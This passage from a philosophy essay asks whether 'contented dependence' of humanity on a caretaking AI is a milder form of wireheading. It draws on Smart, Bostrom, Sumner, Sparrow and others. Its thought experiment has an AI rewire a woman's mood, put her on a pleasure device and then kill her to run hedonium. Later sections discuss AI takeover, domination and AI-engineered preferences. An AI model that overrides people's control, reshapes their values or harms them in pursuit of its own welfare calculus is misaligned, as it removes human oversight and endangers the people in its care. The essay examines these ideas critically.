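Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label draws attention away from people who reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species. They hope that these posthumans will be "extensions of us", perhaps because people will have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. This could happen even under Bostrom's compromise, which would set the Milky Way aside for us. If its inhabitants all chose to become posthuman spirits, there might eventually be no human beings there either.

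## Is contented dependence a milder form of wireheading?

In his half of the book by Smart and Williams, J. J. C. Smart imagines a society that resembles both contented dependence and wireheading. Automatic factories make nearly everything, people are comfortable and safe from disease, and they work only a few hours a week. They spend much of their free time using a switch to send current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Smart pictures one of these electrode operators as a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking.

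Smart wants to protest that people were made for higher things, but he knows that evolution did not make them for anything. He also looks for an objection that a hedonist could accept. Overeating spoils later pleasures by making people ill, and electrodes might have a similar effect. Or people might enjoy them so much that they neglect everything else and the human race dies out. These are guesses about side effects, so Smart supposes that there are none. The operator does a full share of work at the office or the factory, then goes home and spends a few contented hours using the electrodes. Smart asks whether this would be the society we have been striving for, and answers that "the pure hedonist would have to say that it was".

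He assumes that the current feels good, although the rats that pressed a lever for it may have "wanted" it without "liking" it.

### Being contented and welcoming the prospect

Smart has no doubt that the electrode operator would be contented and would enjoy himself, but hesitates to call him happy. Part of his explanation is that people can dislike the prospect of a state in which they would be contented. We now want other things, such as to write a book or get into a cricket team, so we would be annoyed to learn that we had to become electrode operators tomorrow, even if we knew that we would be perfectly satisfied from then on.

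The reverse also happens. Smart once bought a cable car ticket knowing that he would soon wish he hadn't, and halfway up the mountain he fervently wished it. Yet he would have been annoyed if he had been unable to buy the ticket.

Many people can believe that their descendants would be satisfied with dependence and still hate the idea, as Smart did with the electrodes. But disliking a way of life in advance is weak evidence that it is worse, because people born into dependence might be equally dismayed at the prospect of running their own hospitals, even if they would come to enjoy it. Being contented with a way of life afterwards is also weak evidence that it is no worse. Smart notes that Socrates might be perfectly contented if he became a fool, and few people would conclude that he had lost nothing.

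Smart also thinks that "happy" is partly a word of approval. He says we call people happy only if they are fairly contented, enjoy themselves much of the time, and are in a state of mind that we look favourably on and would be glad to share. Two people could therefore agree about everything the operator feels but disagree about whether he is happy.

*True Happiness*, by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, reports five studies of a related idea. In one, participants read about a janitor, a nurse or an uncle who generally felt good, rarely felt bad and was highly satisfied with life. Some read that this person lived a morally good life, for example by caring for sick children, and others read that the person did terrible things. Participants rated the good person as happier, although both people's feelings were described identically. Even academics who study happiness showed this effect.

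This supports Smart's view that "happy" does more than describe feelings. But the last study suggests that moral value is the only kind of value included in the ordinary meaning of happiness. The electrode operator harms nobody, so people who find his life trivial need not think it immoral, and they might call him happy and still not want to be him.

A defender of the no-loss claim should therefore be careful with the word "happy". A critic could accept that dependent people feel as good as their ancestors did but refuse to call them happy, because that would sound like approval. The defender can avoid this problem by saying that dependent people have as much pleasure as their ancestors did.

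### A series from dependence to hedonium

Suppose Ines lives in contented dependence and gets 50 units of pleasure a day, mostly from her friends and games. The AI that looks after her then makes a series of changes.

The AI introduces artificial companions who never cancel a visit and always find her funny, so she gradually sees less of her human friends. Next, it adjusts her brain so that her mood is always higher, although her mood still responds to good and bad news. It then gives her a device like the one Smart imagined, which she uses for four hours every evening. Later she uses it for all sixteen waking hours, while machines feed and wash her. Finally, the AI painlessly kills her and uses the energy that kept her alive to run hedonium.

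Suppose her raised mood gives her 5 units of pleasure an hour and the device gives her 30. Evening use then brings her daily total to (12 × 5) + (4 × 30) = 180, and all-day use brings it to 16 × 30 = 480. If hedonium gets a hundred times as much pleasure from energy as an ordinary person does, the last change brings the total to 5,000.

| Condition | Units of pleasure a day |
|---|---|
| Friends and games | 50 |
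| Companions tuned to please | 60 |
| Regulated mood | 80 |
| Stimulation in the evenings | 180 |
| Stimulation all day | 480 |
| Hedonium using the same energy | 5,000 |

A total hedonic utilitarian has to call every change an improvement unless it reduces pleasure somewhere else. One of Smart's worries was that if his electrode operators lost interest in everything else, nobody would be left to grow the food. AI care removes that worry, because Ines's machines would keep feeding her. A hedonist with a person-affecting view would approve of every change except the last, which does Ines no good.

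Herbert W. Franke told a similar story in his 1963 novel *The Orchid Cage*, which Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan describe in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). Intelligent machines must make people as happy as possible. Many organs can cause pain, so the machines remove all the unnecessary ones until only disembodied pleasure centres remain.

The changes differ in more than the amount of pleasure. BLTC Research, which promotes David Pearce's ideas, insists that raising someone's normal level of mood is very different from stimulating their reward system with an electric current. It compares the first to being born with a strong constitution and the second to a continuous injection of steroids. After the adjustment to her mood, Ines would still be pleased when a friend called and less pleased when the friend left. A hedonist can agree that this difference is important,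 but has to judge it by its effect on total pleasure.

The claim that contented dependence is a milder form of wireheading could mean that the two conditions lack the same goods, that the same reasoning justifies both, or that dependence tends to lead to wireheading. Each of these readings could be true while the others are false.

### Do the two conditions lack the same goods?

Before the changes, Ines can have close friends, forgive them when they disappoint her, and grieve if one of them dies. She can study astronomy, although she can't check the AI's budget. She can play chess, as people do now even though computers are far better at it, and she can plan a wedding or spend a year writing songs. Once she is on the device all day, she has little or none of this, and her pleasure would be the same whether her friends were alive or dead.

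From the start, she has no real say in how her society works and no prospect of regaining one. People can use electrodes and still have a say. Smart's operator still goes to work, and the imaginary wireheads Link and Leona have jobs and understand their surroundings. If AI did not run their society, they could spend every evening in bliss and still vote out the government, so who runs a society is a separate question from where its people get their pleasure.

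| | People run their society | AI runs their society |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure comes mainly from activities | Life today | Contented dependence |
| Pleasure comes mainly from a device | Independent wireheads | Wireheads under AI care |

A dependent person may have much more friendship and knowledge than a wirehead but less control, so with respect to control, contented dependence is not a milder form of wireheading. For people who value achievement, though, the two conditions have something in common. A full-time wirehead achieves nothing, and a dependent person achieves little that anyone needs, because the AI could have done it better.

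In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what could make life good if people develop superintelligent AI safely, govern it well, and are then left with nothing useful to do. Losing paid work is the lesser problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by educating themselves for leisure, learning to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation, as some groups in the past have done. The harder problem comes when technology also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their own time. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept, or to study if AI could edit knowledge into their brains. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that parents might even slightly harm their children by raising them themselves, because an AI could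 do it better.

Bostrom offers five sources of value that could survive this, which he calls rings of defence. They are:

- pleasure, which technology could supply in enormous amounts
- rich experience, such as contemplating beauty or deep truths
- activities that people do for their own sake
- artificial purpose, in which people take on goals in order to have something to strive for
- ties to other people and to traditions, which can give someone a task that no machine can do for them

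In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander treats Bostrom's first suggestion as a fallback. If people in this world found nothing else to do, they could still live in perfect bliss, and a good device could make that bliss more varied than any drug does. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a parent at the birth of a first child, then feel something quite different that afternoon. Technology could even supply a feeling of deep meaning. But some people would consider this cheating, and Alexander presents Bostrom's other suggestions as answers for people with increasingly strict standards.

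The least strict people could spend their time on great books, with brains improved to appreciate them. Even Shakespeare might offer nothing new after a few decades of study, so Bostrom also recommends smaller pleasures. Someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. People who want a challenge could climb Everest on foot, as climbers do now even though they could hire a helicopter. If a climber insists on making a difference to someone, another person could promise to be sad unless the climber reaches the summit. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. Religious rituals seem more genuine, since a robot can't fast on someone's behalf. Honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her also seems more genuine.

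Contented dependence could include almost all of this, while a life spent pressing a button includes only the pleasure. Bostrom's book therefore gives good reason to think that the two conditions don't lack the same goods.

Reviewers doubt that these goods are as secure or as valuable as Bostrom hopes. Alexander points out that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much a given person can lift. If a computer could predict everyone's results from their genes and training, there might be little reason to hold competitions. Religion might suffer similarly if people became intelligent enough to find out which religion, if any, was true.

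Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton makes the more general objection that he does not explain how to weigh these goods against each other. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's world could not do. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good. But if Metz is right, we cannot say whether Ines's life was better than her great-grandmother's without knowing how much beauty makes up for a given loss of meaning.

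In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book, Bayesian Investor is less worried about purpose. The reviewer notes that Bostrom spends much of the book looking for purpose in people's relationships with each other, and mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The reviewer finds this brief point a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. Someone from such a culture might see little wrong with a life in which nobody needs their work.

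Bostrom's world also differs from contented dependence in who controls the AI. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson says Bostrom asks in the book how people like him would want to live if they had "full eternal control" of extremely capable AI. Hanson thinks people are unlikely to keep such control for long. If they lost it, their friends and games would last only as long as the AI allowed them. Alexander's favourite idea in the book is Bostrom's suggestion of zones where the technology does not work, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse there really dies. People who controlled the AI could set up such a zone and debate its rules, and Alexander suggests that this politics might itself be a source of meaning. In contented dependence, the AI would decide whether the zone existed and whether to rescue the climber.

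### Does the same reasoning justify both?

Suppose a hedonist argues that Ines lost nothing when her society became dependent on AI, because she has as much pleasure as before. The hedonist must also say that she loses nothing when she starts using the device all day, since her pleasure rises from 50 units to 480. If she objected beforehand that she would lose her friends, the hedonist would have to answer that she would lose only a source of pleasure and gain a better one.

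But someone can think Ines would lose nothing without thinking she ought to use the device. The no-loss claim requires only that she be no worse off than people were before, and at 50 units she meets that standard. The argument for wireheading needs the further claim that we should seek more pleasure when we can get it. A hedonist who accepts only the no-loss claim can be satisfied with friends and games, but still has to admit that Ines is missing out on 430 units a day.

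Others could defend contented dependence on grounds that do not support wireheading. An objective list theorist who values friendship, knowledge and play highly and political control very little could call Ines's first condition excellent and her life on the device terrible. A desire theorist might say that she is well off in her first condition because she gets what she wants, and that the device would be bad for her if she wanted to stay with her friends. Someone who cares only about contentment could say that she was already fully contented, so the device had nothing to add.

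Contented dependence and wireheading therefore have the same justification only if the justification is hedonism, or something close to it.

### Does dependence lead to wireheading?

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) make the most direct case that contented dependence is a milder form of wireheading. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, they argue that ways of stimulating the brain's reward system are becoming more powerful, cheaper and easier to get. Future methods might include implants, magnetic fields, or home-grown yeast that makes drugs. Some could spread as knowledge alone, leaving the police with nothing to confiscate. If many people already had a medical implant, for instance, they might only need to learn how to change its settings.

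Turchin and Denkenberger expect automation to increase demand for wireheading. Many people might be out of work and live on a basic income. People with little to do now turn to sport, television, computer games and alcohol, and might later turn to stronger stimulation. AI would make entertainment harder to resist by learning what each person finds most rewarding. People might also keep asking their AI to make every situation a little more pleasant. If enough of them stopped working, having children and looking after themselves, civilisation could decline.

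The first half of this story fits contented dependence well, but the second half fits less well because AI would keep the power stations running whatever people did. A society under AI care could contain many wireheads for a long time without collapsing.

The evidence for the story is thin, and much of it concerns addictive drugs. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a 1976 experiment in which monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day. Most of the monkeys with access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, but three of the five with access to another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the whole month. One survivor ate very little at first but was eating normally again by the thirteenth day. The experiment shows that some drugs are deadly when the supply is unlimited, but it is weak evidence of what people with friends and games would do with a safe device.

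Turchin and Denkenberger's evidence about people comes mainly from the history of alcohol, opium and other addictions, and from the 1986 case of the woman who neglected her family to stimulate her thalamus. They offer no data on whether people with secure incomes and plenty of free time seek more intense pleasures. They also report that Russians have been drinking less as they find better alternatives such as social networks and games, which suggests that people can also drift away from intense pleasures.

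Some of Turchin and Denkenberger's sources are also weak. They draw repeatedly on Taylor's *Wireheading* (2012), a paper written for a university course, for how to make wireheading safe. They also cite an essay by Tomasik (2014) for the claim that humanity as a whole is moving towards wireheading. Tomasik mentions this idea, giving junk food, films and video games as examples, but he credits it to a friend and mainly argues that wireheading may be fairly uncommon. Turchin and Denkenberger's manuscript is also unfinished, and the definition they set out to give of a "reward-stimulating technology overhang" is missing.

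They are cautious about their conclusion. They think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and point out that most people never try hard drugs even though they could. They also expect the variety of possible pleasures to give some protection, since most people would rather live a diverse life than press a button.

Tomasik gives another reason why people might refuse. We judge a device by what we care about now, and most of us care about more than our own pleasure. Suppose a mother gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and that of each of her two children a weight of 0.5. If all three have 50 units, she values the situation at

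50 + (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 50) = 100

She would refuse a device that raised her own happiness to 90 if it led her to neglect the children and their happiness fell to 5 units each, because the total would then be only 95.

Dependence on AI would weaken this protection. If an AI looked after the children perfectly well, they would stay at 50 units and the total with the device would be 140. A nurse whose patients no longer needed her would be in the same position. People would still have reasons that a machine can't remove, such as wanting to raise their children themselves or write their own songs. Those reasons might be enough, but nobody knows how strong they would remain after several generations of not being needed. This seems a better argument for a link between dependence and wireheading than the animal experiments, although it too lacks direct evidence.

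Wireheading may also lead to dependence, because a society of wireheads would need a carer and might hand power to AI for that reason. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people might choose constant bliss if they could be sure of food and care, and that even good wireheading should take place under the control of "some paternalistic entity".

The fear that comfort will ruin humanity is much older than the idea of wireheading. Sandberg and Moynihan trace it to Victorian Britain, where the biologist Ray Lankester wondered whether people in an industrial society were becoming "intellectual barnacles". He had in mind *Sacculina*, a barnacle that begins life with a head and a segmented body, then attaches itself to a host and becomes a shapeless blob that lives off it. In the 1930s, the novelist Olaf Stapledon described a civilisation that collapsed because of skullcaps that stimulated the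 brain directly. By 1964, Stanisław Lem was comparing Olds's rats to people who enjoyed films and Disneyland. Sandberg and Moynihan warn that we should suspect an idea this old and recurrent of being a preconception. The fear may still be right, but its familiarity should not make us more confident in it.

Contentedly dependent people who had permanently lost control to an AI could not stop it from wireheading them if it decided that this was good for them. It could also refuse them a wireheading device indefinitely. Dependence therefore makes wireheading easier to bring about, but it doesn't make it likely.

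### Small steps and large differences

It is hard to say exactly where Ines's life stops being a good one. The AI could divide each change into hundreds of smaller ones, such as one more artificial friend or five more minutes on the device. This can make it seem arbitrary to accept the beginning of the series and reject the end.

But two things can be different even if no sharp line separates them. If we heat a bath a tenth of a degree at a time, no single step turns it from pleasant to dangerous, yet a warm bath is not a mild case of scalding. Similarly, there may be no exact minute at which evening use of the device becomes too much. Someone can be unsure about five hours a day and still be sure that sixteen is worse than none.

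Nearly everyone can also approve of each step and still reject the result. Suppose six people judge the series. One thinks that only pleasure matters and approves of every change. Each of the other five objects to a different change and approves of the rest. One objects to losing human friends, another to the adjustment of mood, another to bliss without any activity behind it, another to giving up all knowledge and plans, and the last to killing Ines. Each of these five thinks that the pleasure from all the other changes combined could not make up for that one loss. Every change then has the support of five of the six people, but five of the six also think that the end of the series is worse than the beginning.

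Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) make a similar point about series of populations in which each seems better than the one before. They argue that some are only "almost better" than their predecessors. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, but the same is not true of "almost better". A single mind can be in the same position as the six judges if there are several reasonable ways to weigh friendship, knowledge and pleasure, and no fact about which is correct.

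A strict hedonist can't use this solution. If pleasure is all that matters, each change in the table is an improvement, so the end must be better than the beginning. People who can't believe that have a reason to doubt hedonism, but they don't have to doubt that friends and games are good.

The last change, from the fifth condition to the sixth, seems to cross a clear line. Until then, Ines is there to enjoy each increase, and a hedonist can say that it is good for her. In the sixth condition, she is no longer there to benefit. The AI could blur this line by doing what Franke's machines do, removing her memory and language little by little until only the pleasure remained. In the excerpt on Qualia Computing, Pearce also questions whether there was ever a lasting self to preserve. If his doubt is justified, it applies to ordinary life as much as to hedonium, and we would have to explain why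 anyone should save for old age. If it isn't, then at some point in the gradual version, perhaps an unclear one, Ines ceases to exist and the AI is still making pleasure but no longer doing anything for her.

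## Does hedonium discredit the no-loss claim?

Someone who finds hedonium repellent may reject hedonism by reductio, then conclude that the no-loss claim must also be wrong because hedonists are its most obvious defenders.

1. The no-loss claim rests on hedonism.
2. If hedonism is true, a universe of hedonium is better than any human future.
3. Some human futures are at least as good as a universe of hedonium.
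4. So hedonism is false.
5. So the no-loss claim has lost its support.

The argument fails because hedonism alone does not imply that hedonium is better than human life. To reach that conclusion, a hedonist must also accept welfarism and hold, among other things, that possible beings count as much as actual ones and that pleasure adds up without limit. The case for the no-loss claim needs welfarism but not the other assumptions. A defender of the claim can therefore agree that hedonium would be no improvement on human life and still say that a contented, dependent humanity has lost nothing.

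The no-loss claim can also rest on views other than hedonism. A person might think that contentment is what matters, or that dependence on AI leaves people with all the friendship and knowledge they need.

### The same pleasure from a device

A fairer test would use only the assumptions behind the hedonist's case for the no-loss claim. Suppose the AI that looks after Ines takes away her friends and games and gives her a device that produces exactly the 50 units of pleasure a day she had before. This creates no new beings, and Ines has the same amount of pleasure, so the test doesn't depend on the claim that more pleasure is better. If welfare is only pleasure, she has lost nothing, for the same reason that a dependent humanity has lost nothing. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must reject that premise, and without it the hedonist's case fails.

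This threatens the claim more than hedonium does, because the defender can't answer it by refusing to count possible beings. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, describes a similar pair of lives, which Crisp devised to improve on Nozick's experience machine. One is rich in friendship, knowledge and pleasure. The other feels exactly the same from the inside but is spent entirely in a computer simulation. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and Pummer accepts that this is counterintuitive, though he goes on to argue for hedonism.

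*Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner 1992) quotes an example from the philosopher James Griffin that is closer to dependence on AI. Griffin imagines a personal despot who could give him better experiences than he could give himself. Griffin would still want to run his own life, unless the despot did a far better job of it. Sumner asks how much better the despot would have to be, and on what scale anyone could compare good experiences with control. But even if Griffin accepted the offer, he would be trading away something he valued, whereas a hedonist has to say that he gave up nothing of value in itself.

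Some of our reluctance may come from fear. Sumner points out that people who picture the experience machine realistically soon worry about power failures and sadistic operators. It is at least as hard to imagine an all-powerful AI without worrying that it will stop being kind. Sumner nevertheless concludes that the preference for reality is partly about welfare. People who discover that their friends' affection was a deception feel hurt, which suggests that they cared about the affection itself as well as how it felt.

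### If hedonism is false

A claim can be true even if an argument for it fails. If a man's evidence that his grandmother was born in Lisbon is a birth certificate that turns out to be forged, she may still have been born there.

Suppose you are 60% confident in hedonism and sure that, if it is true, dependent people have lost nothing compared with their ancestors. If it is false, you think there is a 20% chance that another theory leads to the same conclusion. Your confidence in the no-loss claim should then be

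0.6 + (0.4 × 0.2) = 68%

If thinking about hedonium lowers your confidence in hedonism to 24%, as in the earlier example, your confidence in the no-loss claim should fall to

0.24 + (0.76 × 0.2) = 39%

You now think the no-loss claim is probably false, but you have not refuted it. To refute it, you would have to show that contented dependence on AI lacks something that matters.

### Lost compared with what?

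A total hedonic utilitarian can attack the no-loss claim from the opposite direction, by accepting hedonism and asking how much pleasure there could have been. Suppose ten billion people now get 5 units of pleasure a year each, or 50 billion in total. These units are much larger than those in the examples about Ines. In contented dependence, people would get 8 units each, or 80 billion in total. Hedonium made from the same resources would produce 80,000 billion.

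Dependence is therefore 60% better than the present, but it produces 99.9% less pleasure than was possible. We could also compare it with two other futures. In one, people keep control and use AI as a tool, and each person gets, say, 9 units a year. In the other, everyone alive uses a pleasure device and gets, say, 80 units a year.

| Alternative to dependence | Total pleasure a year | Dependence, at 80 billion |
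|---|---|---|
| Life today | 50 billion | 30 billion more |
| People keep control of AI | 90 billion | 10 billion less |
| Everyone alive uses a device | 800 billion | 720 billion less |
| Hedonium | 80,000 billion | 79,920 billion less |

Whether humanity has lost anything depends on what we compare dependence with. One reason to compare it with life today is that someone who never wins the lottery has not lost the jackpot. But we also speak of losing things we never had, as when courts compensate an injured apprentice for wages the apprentice would have earned. That supports comparing dependence with what would otherwise have happened. Nobody knows whether people who kept control of AI would be happier than people who gave it up.

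In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that losing control could be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's. A total hedonic utilitarian would agree, but would measure the loss in pleasure that hedonium could have produced.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe on many views that value creating good new lives. They suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans the other 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even their small share astronomically large.

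Contented dependence could be how people live on that 0.01%. A total hedonic utilitarian would have little objection if the AI in charge used the other 99.99% to make hedonium, but would call the outcome a catastrophe if the AI left it unused, however happy the people were. Whether humans or AI were in control would not matter in itself to the utilitarian.

### Five defenders of the claim

The no-loss claim could appeal to at least five kinds of people, who would say different things about wireheading and hedonium.

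| Defender | Wireheading | Hedonium | Contented dependence | Has humanity lost nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonist | Better than dependence | Best of all | Better than today, but a vast waste | Only compared with the past |
| Person-affecting hedonist | Best for everyone alive | No reason to make it | Good, but far from the best | Only compared with the past |
| Holder of a contentment view | Acceptable, but unnecessary | No benefit to contented people | As good as anything, if people stay contented | Yes |
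| Desire theorist | Good for those who want it | Good only for minds that want it | Good if people get what they want | Only if no wish for self-rule goes unmet |
| Pluralist about welfare | A poor life | Worth little | Depends on which goods survive | Only if control is not one of the goods |

The total hedonist is the least reliable of these allies. Someone who counts all possible pleasure equally can't dismiss the pleasure hedonium would have produced just because nobody ever had it. The total hedonist can say that people are happier than their ancestors, but can't say that nothing important is missing.

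### Hedonists who count only some people's pleasure

A person-affecting hedonist can refuse to replace people with hedonium but still has to prefer wireheading them, as in the example of the ten people. If a device could give everyone alive 80 units a year, contented dependence would deprive each of them of 72 units a year.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a weaker view, which gives extra weight to existing people's interests without ignoring possible beings. Suppose that existing people's pleasure counts 500 times as much as that of beings we might create. Using the totals above, wireheading everyone alive scores 800 × 500 = 400,000, hedonium scores 80,000, and contented dependence scores 80 × 500 = 40,000. Giving existing people enough extra weight can make wireheading better than hedonium, but no amount of it can make dependence better than wireheading.

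A person-affecting hedonist also has trouble with later generations. Like climate policy, the choice between control and dependence affects who is born, so dependence has not made life worse for someone born a century into it, as long as that life is worth living. This reasoning seems to support the no-loss claim, but it also has an implausible implication. If the AI's policy changed who was born and left everyone born after the takeover with only 1 unit of pleasure a year instead of 8, a strict person-affecting hedonist would have to say that it made none of them worse off, as long as their lives were still worth living.

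The hedonist could explain what is wrong with the stingier AI by saying that it is better for future people to have good lives than for different people to have worse ones. This is reasonable, but it would also let us compare dependent people with the happier people, including wireheads, who might have lived in their place. The no-loss claim would then be open to challenge.

### People who are satisfied with their lives

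The no-loss claim is easiest to defend on the contentment view. If people want nothing they do not have, neither wireheading nor hedonium would improve their lives, and they lose nothing by living under AI care.

This view does not require anyone to use a pleasure device, but its defenders struggle to object to one. If a sedative made Ines perfectly content to sit alone in an empty room, someone who valued only peace of mind would have to say that she was no worse off for losing her friends. A defender who doesn't believe that has to consider what people are content with, not only whether they are content.

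Sumner's essay offers one way to do this. Sumner finds the following argument in Bentham, Mill and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick:

1. Nothing except welfare is worth having for its own sake.
2. To fare well is to be happy.
3. To be happy is to have pleasure and be free from pain.
4. So nothing except pleasure is worth having for its own sake.

Sumner thinks the argument goes wrong in its claim about happiness and pleasure. Someone can reject that claim and still hold that a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied with it by their own standards. Sumner tentatively suggests that this satisfaction should be a response to how things really are. On this account, a man floating in a tank who seems to himself to be playing tennis is not enjoying a game of tennis, because there is no game.

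This is much better for the defender. Ines's friends and chess games are real, so her satisfaction with them counts in full. If a device merely made her believe she had friends, it would not give her the enjoyment of friendship. She could still enjoy the sensation the device produced, but by her own standards that might be a poor substitute.

But Ines may have got her standards from the AI. Forethought's *Better Futures* warns that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Sumner values the subjective approach because it gives people a say in what counts as good for them. If an AI has arranged for them to approve of whatever it provides, they no longer have much of a say.

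*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats this as a form of disempowerment. It argues that people must discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. But it counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the skill is essential to seeing one's situation accurately, judging what one values or acting on those values. By this standard, Ines might lose nothing important by being unable to run a power station, but she would lose something important if she could no longer decide what she cared about without asking the AI.

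A defender could point out that nobody invents their values from nothing, and that parents and schools have always shaped what children want. But children can usually meet people who disagree with their parents, while a child in contented dependence might meet only people whose tastes the same AI had formed.

### Desires, including those of the dead

A desire theorist can reject wireheading for anyone who doesn't want it and call contented dependence good for people who want it. On this view, hedonium made of minds without desires would have no welfare.

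Desire theorists have to worry instead about our being replaced by Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds, which want only that there be at least fourteen stars. Counting only desires endorsed on reflection, as some desire theorists do, wouldn't exclude these minds, because a designer could make them endorse their wish about the stars. If the total amount of satisfied desire matters, they might have a better claim to our resources than we do. Desire theorists could avoid this by counting only the desires of people who will exist whatever we choose.

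But then it matters which of those people's desires count. Many people alive now want their descendants to govern themselves. On a simple desire theory, a desire is fulfilled if what the person wanted happens, whether or not the person finds out. Permanent dependence would therefore frustrate the desires of millions of people who died before it began. If so, someone has lost something, even though nobody alive is dissatisfied.

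Desire theories imply that events after a person's death could make their life go better or worse, which Sumner finds embarrassing for those theories. A benefit seems to need someone to receive it, and later events can't change a life that is over. Sumner therefore thinks that something can affect people's welfare only if it affects their experience. A desire theorist who accepts this can ignore the wishes of the dead, which helps the no-loss claim. But accepting it also brings the theory closer to the contentment view and its difficulties.

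The AI could also give each new generation only desires that it could easily fulfil. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design digital minds to consent to protecting human privileges. They point out that parents and cultures routinely teach children certain values, but that genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions would be more controversial. The same doubt applies to dependent humans. If an AI had designed them never to want self-government, their not wanting it would be poor evidence that they were better off without it.

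### Adding friendship, knowledge and freedom

A pluralist about welfare believes that several things are good for people in themselves. This is the most natural position for someone who is drawn to contented dependence but horrified by hedonium. Hedonium could lack friendship, knowledge and achievement, while Ines has at least some of each before the AI starts making changes.

To defend the no-loss claim, a hedonist needs evidence only that people still enjoy themselves, but a pluralist also needs evidence that they still understand enough about the world, achieve things worth achieving and have whatever kind of freedom is good for them. The usual description of contented dependence includes little about these other goods beyond the fact that people have lost control.

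Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes it easier to see what kind of power is missing. Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form social connections.
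- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

Contented dependence disenfranchises people by definition, but it need not incapacitate them, at least while the AI lets them arrange their own friendships and pastimes. A pluralist who cares about the power to build a good life but not about influence over civilisation could therefore still accept the no-loss claim.

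That pluralist can point out that few individuals have much influence to lose. If ten billion people shared control of civilisation equally, losing their share would hardly change anyone's life. A critic can answer that people also benefit from living in a society that can correct its mistakes, even if their own votes rarely matter. But if humanity as a whole loses something and no individual is worse off, a welfarist can't count the loss. To say that it matters, the critic has to reject welfarism, as Adams does in treating human history as a shared project with a value of its own.

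Domination is harder to dismiss, because it concerns each person's own freedom. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people who depend on a kindly superintelligent AI would be unfree, like the pets of a kind owner. The argument draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that someone dominates you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they ever do. A government can have great power without dominating its citizens, provided they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. People who contentedly depend on an AI could not overthrow it.

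Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. People living under a much more powerful AI would have reason to keep it pleased, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. A defender can reply that contented people may feel no such pressure. Sparrow thinks they would still be unfree, because their safety would depend on what the AI wanted.

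Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. We could not overthrow an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God either, so if a friendly AI would dominate us, such a God would too. Anyone who wants this God to exist must therefore reject at least one of Sparrow's premises.

Sparrow doubts that an AI built so that it could never want to harm us would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. If an AI's good intentions were equally secure, it might be less like a fickle owner than Sparrow suggests.

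Luck gives a good reason to doubt that domination is always bad overall, but this gives the no-loss claim only limited support. A believer may think God's care is worth some loss of freedom, which implies that there is a loss. A dependent humanity would also have given up control it once had over its own affairs, whereas people never had control over God to give up.

### Better off overall, or nothing lost

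For a hedonist, pleasure is the only good, so people who have as much welfare as before have lost nothing of value. A pluralist recognizes several goods, and a person can lose some of one while her overall welfare stays the same or rises. If Ines loses 10 points of freedom and gains 15 points of pleasure, she is better off overall, but she has still lost some freedom. The pluralist can say that dependence was worth it, but to say that nothing was lost, they would have to show that no good was diminished.

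How large the loss is depends on how the goods combine. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum, so that one serious flaw can destroy most of it. We can apply the same idea to a life. Suppose that people in contented dependence score 0.9 out of 1 for pleasure, friendship, knowledge and health, but only 0.1 for freedom. Their average score is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.74

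If we multiply the scores instead, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.07

A pluralist who averages the scores for different goods could call this a good life, while one who multiplies them would call it a very poor one. Multiplying would also give a harshly low score to anyone today who has happy friendships and excellent health but very little freedom.

Pummer raises a different problem about how pleasure combines with other goods. It seems that a life of constant, severe pain with no pleasure can't be extremely good, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. A pluralist could explain this by limiting how much goods other than pleasure can add to a life. In one of Pummer's examples, the limit is 1,000 points: 5 units of these goods add 300 points, 200 units add 999, and 500 units add 999.99.

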